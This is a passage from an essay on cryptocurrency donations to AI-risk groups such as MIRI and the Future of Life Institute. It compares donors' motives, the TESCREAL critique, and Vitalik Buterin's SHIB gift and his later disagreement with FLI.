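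Pine therefore had the trait, the money and an interest in neglected causes, but seems to have given MIRI little or nothing. In the December 2017 campaign, MIRI received only about $170,000 in cryptocurrency from donors other than Buterin, Calderon, Marius van Voorden and the poker players. In 2018 it received about $150,000 besides the gift from the second anonymous Ether investor. Both totals are too small to include a gift of the Pineapple Fund's average size, about $929,000.

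This suggests that a willingness to act early can lead people to unusual causes, but that something else has to direct them to AI risk. Pine's own explanation is consistent with this. In the fund's closing statement, reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Pineapple Fund* (2022), Pine wrote of choosing causes "I believe in, or causes I know will work from my experiences", and someone who had spent years reading about AI risk would have chosen different ones.

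Donors who made their money in other technologies also share the trait, so early wealth from new technology of any kind may be a better description than cryptocurrency wealth. Peter Thiel, who made his fortune from PayPal and an early investment in Facebook, gave to MIRI before most people had heard of Bitcoin. Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and Tallinn helped build Skype. Of the twelve donors MIRI lists as having given at least $500,000, seven are not described as cryptocurrency investors or founders.

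Famous donors are also a skewed sample, because they are visible because their purchases made them rich. Many people who acted just as boldly bought coins that became worthless or sold Bitcoin at $10, and had nothing to give. A fair test would compare the giving of early buyers with that of people who became equally rich by buying late or by luck in an ordinary business, which can't be done from the cases of a few rich donors.

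### Sudden wealth and tax relief

A simpler explanation is that people who suddenly became rich gave some of their money away, partly to reduce their taxes. If so, we would expect cryptocurrency donors to have given to many causes, with a small share going to AI risk.

The boom increased giving. Bitcoin rose from about $1,000 to nearly $20,000 during 2017, and cryptocurrency gifts to Fidelity Charitable rose from $7 million to almost $70 million (Roberts 2018, *Bitcoin Charity Donations Soared 10-Fold Last Year, Fidelity Says*). The 169 donors gave an average of about $408,000 each. Their gifts included bitcoin and ether, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Is Now Fastest Growing Donation for Fidelity Charitable*.

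Fidelity Charitable's donors get their tax deduction before they choose a charity, so someone with a large gain could give before the December tax deadline without having a cause in mind. A gift to a museum brought the same tax benefit as one to MIRI, so the tax rules can help explain why and when people gave coins, but not why anyone chose AI risk.

Pine described the holdings as "a ludicrous amount of money" that "almost became a weight on me", and decided to give most of the cryptocurrency away after reaching the point where more money would add nothing to Pine's life. Pine did not mention tax in this account.

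Bitcoin's price also affected how much the Pineapple Fund gave. UK Fundraising reported that the fund's bitcoins were worth $86 million, and the fund eventually gave away 5,104 coins, worth $55.75 million in total. If both figures refer to the same number of coins, the price fell from about $16,850 to about $10,900 per coin. The fund supported 60 charities.

The table below compares these sums with MIRI's cryptocurrency income.

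| Gift or recipient | Period | Amount in cryptocurrency | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts to Fidelity Charitable | 2017 | $69 million | donors decide later |
| Pineapple Fund | December 2017 to 2018 | $55.75 million | 60 charities of many kinds |
| Ripple, the company, to DonorsChoose | March 2018 | $29 million | supplies for US schools |
| Gifts to MIRI | 2017 | about $2.5 million | AI risk |
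| Buterin to SENS | February 2018 | $2.4 million | ageing research |
| Gifts to the American Red Cross | 2014 to late 2018 | about $33,200 | disaster relief |

The figures for DonorsChoose and the Red Cross come from The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Making Bank*, which describes the DonorsChoose gift as probably the largest cryptocurrency gift to any nonprofit at the time. Ripple gave it in XRP, the currency McCaleb had given MIRI four years earlier. Ripple's gift was worth about 55 times as much as McCaleb's and went to a popular, uncontroversial cause.

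AI risk received a small share of cryptocurrency donations. MIRI's 2017 cryptocurrency income was less than 5% of what the Pineapple Fund gave and about 4% of what Fidelity Charitable received in cryptocurrency. It was about 2% of the three totals combined.

That share is still large for such a small and unfamiliar cause. Fidelity Charitable (2018) reported that its donors gave $4.5 billion to nearly 127,000 nonprofits in 2017, with the American National Red Cross, Doctors Without Borders and the Salvation Army the most popular. MIRI raised about $3.4 million in conventional currency from all sources that year. Even if all of that had come through Fidelity Charitable, MIRI would have received less than 0.08% of those grants. Its share of the cryptocurrency total was about 25 times as high.

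This comparison is rough. The cryptocurrency total leaves out coins that people gave directly to other charities, so MIRI's true share must have been lower than 2%. But cryptocurrency giving in 2017 would have had to reach about $3.3 billion for MIRI's share to fall to 0.08%. The comparison may also understate giving to AI risk organizations. Fidelity Charitable did not publish which charities its cryptocurrency donors chose, so some of their $69 million may later have gone to these organizations. Tallinn also gave BERI about $5 million that December, in a form nobody recorded. Counting it as cryptocurrency would raise MIRI and BERI's combined share to almost 6%.

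The Red Cross, one of the best-known charities in the United States and among the first to accept Bitcoin, received only 57 Bitcoin gifts over nearly five years, averaging about $580 each. MIRI received about 74 times that total in cryptocurrency in 2017 alone. Cryptocurrency donors mostly supported other causes, but a few favoured AI risk far more than ordinary donors did. Only their existing beliefs can explain why they chose AI risk, since sudden wealth would explain just the size and timing of their gifts.

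### Gebru and Torres on a common ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres describe those beliefs less favorably. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human beings with technology, singularitarians expect machines to surpass people soon, and cosmists hold views close to the extropians'. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, and longtermism is the view that how our actions affect the far future is among the most important considerations in ethics.

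Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap, share their origins and are best understood together. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, their paper on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the ideas behind much of the pursuit of general AI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Torres (2023) made the case for general readers in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Gebru and Torres worry mainly that followers can use the threat of human extinction, or the promise of a vast future population, to justify neglecting or harming people alive today.

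DAIR uses the term "TESCREAL donation" for a cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute that it values at $665 million. On this reading, wealth from a technology that extropians had helped imagine went to an organization promoting another of their concerns, and the donor and recipient supported each other because they shared a worldview.

The mailing lists support the historical part of this account. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Finney, Dai and Szabo belonged to the same movement, and writers who don't share Gebru and Torres's criticisms have documented this connection. Buterin's gifts to ageing research also match a central extropian hope. A shared worldview could affect giving even if not every donor held all seven beliefs, by making AI risk seem like a normal thing to worry about.

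Brennan accepts part of this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. People in Silicon Valley who disagree fiercely about AI often share assumptions that outsiders would find strange. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he thinks it will kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying AI will cause deaths. Both believe that AI will change the future profoundly and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would both look to a medieval peasant like believers in liberal democracy.

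Brennan's main objection is that Torres often treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI but reject transhumanism. Brennan also argues that the disagreement over AI is largely factual. Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction within thirty years has a reason to prevent it without any theory about trillions of future people, because most people alive today would be among the victims.

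The donors' statements fit Brennan's view at least as well. Delo argued from the value of future generations, but McCaleb argued that human-level AI would come soon and affect people's lives. Buterin's 2016 essay is about a design problem. He later gave about ten times as much to GiveWell, which recommends charities that help poor people now, as he gave to MIRI in the same month. That would be a strange choice for someone who cared only about the far future.

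The supposed believers also disagreed about cryptocurrency itself. Buterin was building a network for organizations run by code. Prisco had celebrated Bitcoin's extropian origins, but in *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* he expressed reservations about such organizations because he did not want "inflexible software" to make decisions for people.

Gebru and Torres's account is strongest as a history of a social network. It helps explain how people interested in digital money came across arguments about superintelligence. It is less useful for predicting what a particular donor will support, because their label, "TESCREAL", covers people who want to speed AI up, slow it down or stop it.

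### Buterin and the Future of Life Institute

Buterin's largest gift to an organization working on AI risk came from tokens he had been sent as an advertising stunt. In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke currency, sent him a huge quantity of SHIB tokens so that they could advertise that he owned half the supply. The tokens were soon worth more than $1 billion on paper, and Buterin wanted to get rid of them before the price collapsed. To access them, he had to phone his stepmother in Canada and have her read him a 78-digit number from a paper in his closet. *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI...* (Malwa, 2026) takes this account from a post Buterin published on X on 13 March 2026.

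He sold some of the tokens for Ether and gave about $50 million to GiveWell. He then divided the rest between CryptoRelief, an Indian COVID relief fund, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI had shown him a plan that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work to promote peace and help people find out what is true.

Buterin expected FLI to raise between $10 million and $25 million, because few people were trading SHIB and large sales would push its price down, but FLI raised about $500 million. DAIR's figure of $665 million may be the tokens' recorded value rather than what FLI received for them.

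If FLI had raised only what Buterin expected, his 2021 gifts to FLI and MIRI would have totaled between $14 million and $29 million, well below what he gave GiveWell. Instead, FLI alone received about ten times as much as GiveWell. Most of that money came from FLI selling the tokens for far more than Buterin expected, so it isn't evidence that he ranked AI risk above global poverty.

By 2026 Buterin disagreed with how FLI worked. He wrote in his post that it had turned to "cultural and political action as a primary method", which was quite different from the plan he had supported. FLI had justified the change to him by arguing that general AI was approaching quickly and that somebody had to counter lobbying by large AI companies. Buterin feared that a large, well-funded political campaign could unintentionally produce results that were "both authoritarian and fragile", according to Bitcoinist's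 *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires*.

Buterin gave FLI's work on biological risks as an example. FLI wanted makers of AI models and DNA synthesis machines to design their products to refuse dangerous requests. Buterin thought people would find ways around these safeguards. He worried that supporters would then call for a ban on open-source AI, and finally for a single trusted company to dominate the world. He also objected that governments usually exempt their own security agencies from rules on dangerous technology, even though those agencies can be a source of the danger.

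This account gives only one side, and FLI did not immediately answer Malwa's request for comment. FLI also had a reasonable case for changing its methods, because AI advanced enormously between 2021 and 2026 and keeping to its old plan would have meant ignoring those advances. Buterin still praised some of FLI's work, including a declaration on keeping people in charge of AI that had won support from conservatives, progressives and libertarians.

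He had raised his concerns with FLI several times before making them public, but he could not take the money back. The gift had also turned out to be 20 to 50 times as large as the one in the plan that led him to choose FLI. The anonymous donor who gave MIRI its MKR tokens the same month kept more control by limiting how much MIRI could spend each year. But the limit controlled only the pace of spending, and MIRI, too, turned from technical research to public advocacy before it was allowed to spend the last of the money.

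Buterin's views changed less than FLI's methods. In 2016 he wrote that the biggest lesson of cryptocurrency was decentralization, with several teams doing the same work separately so that one team's mistake would not ruin everything. In late 2026 he applied the same principle in an essay answering Scott Alexander. Under a proposal called "Plan C", AI companies that care about safety would try to gain a decisive lead over less trusted rivals. Buterin replied that the companies would come to distrust one another, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, and he favoured giving more people access to AI models and the means to defend themselves. He also called for international oversight, as EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reports. His distrust of central control, which had drawn him to both Ethereum and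 AI safety, also led him to oppose some of the policies his money might now help to promote.
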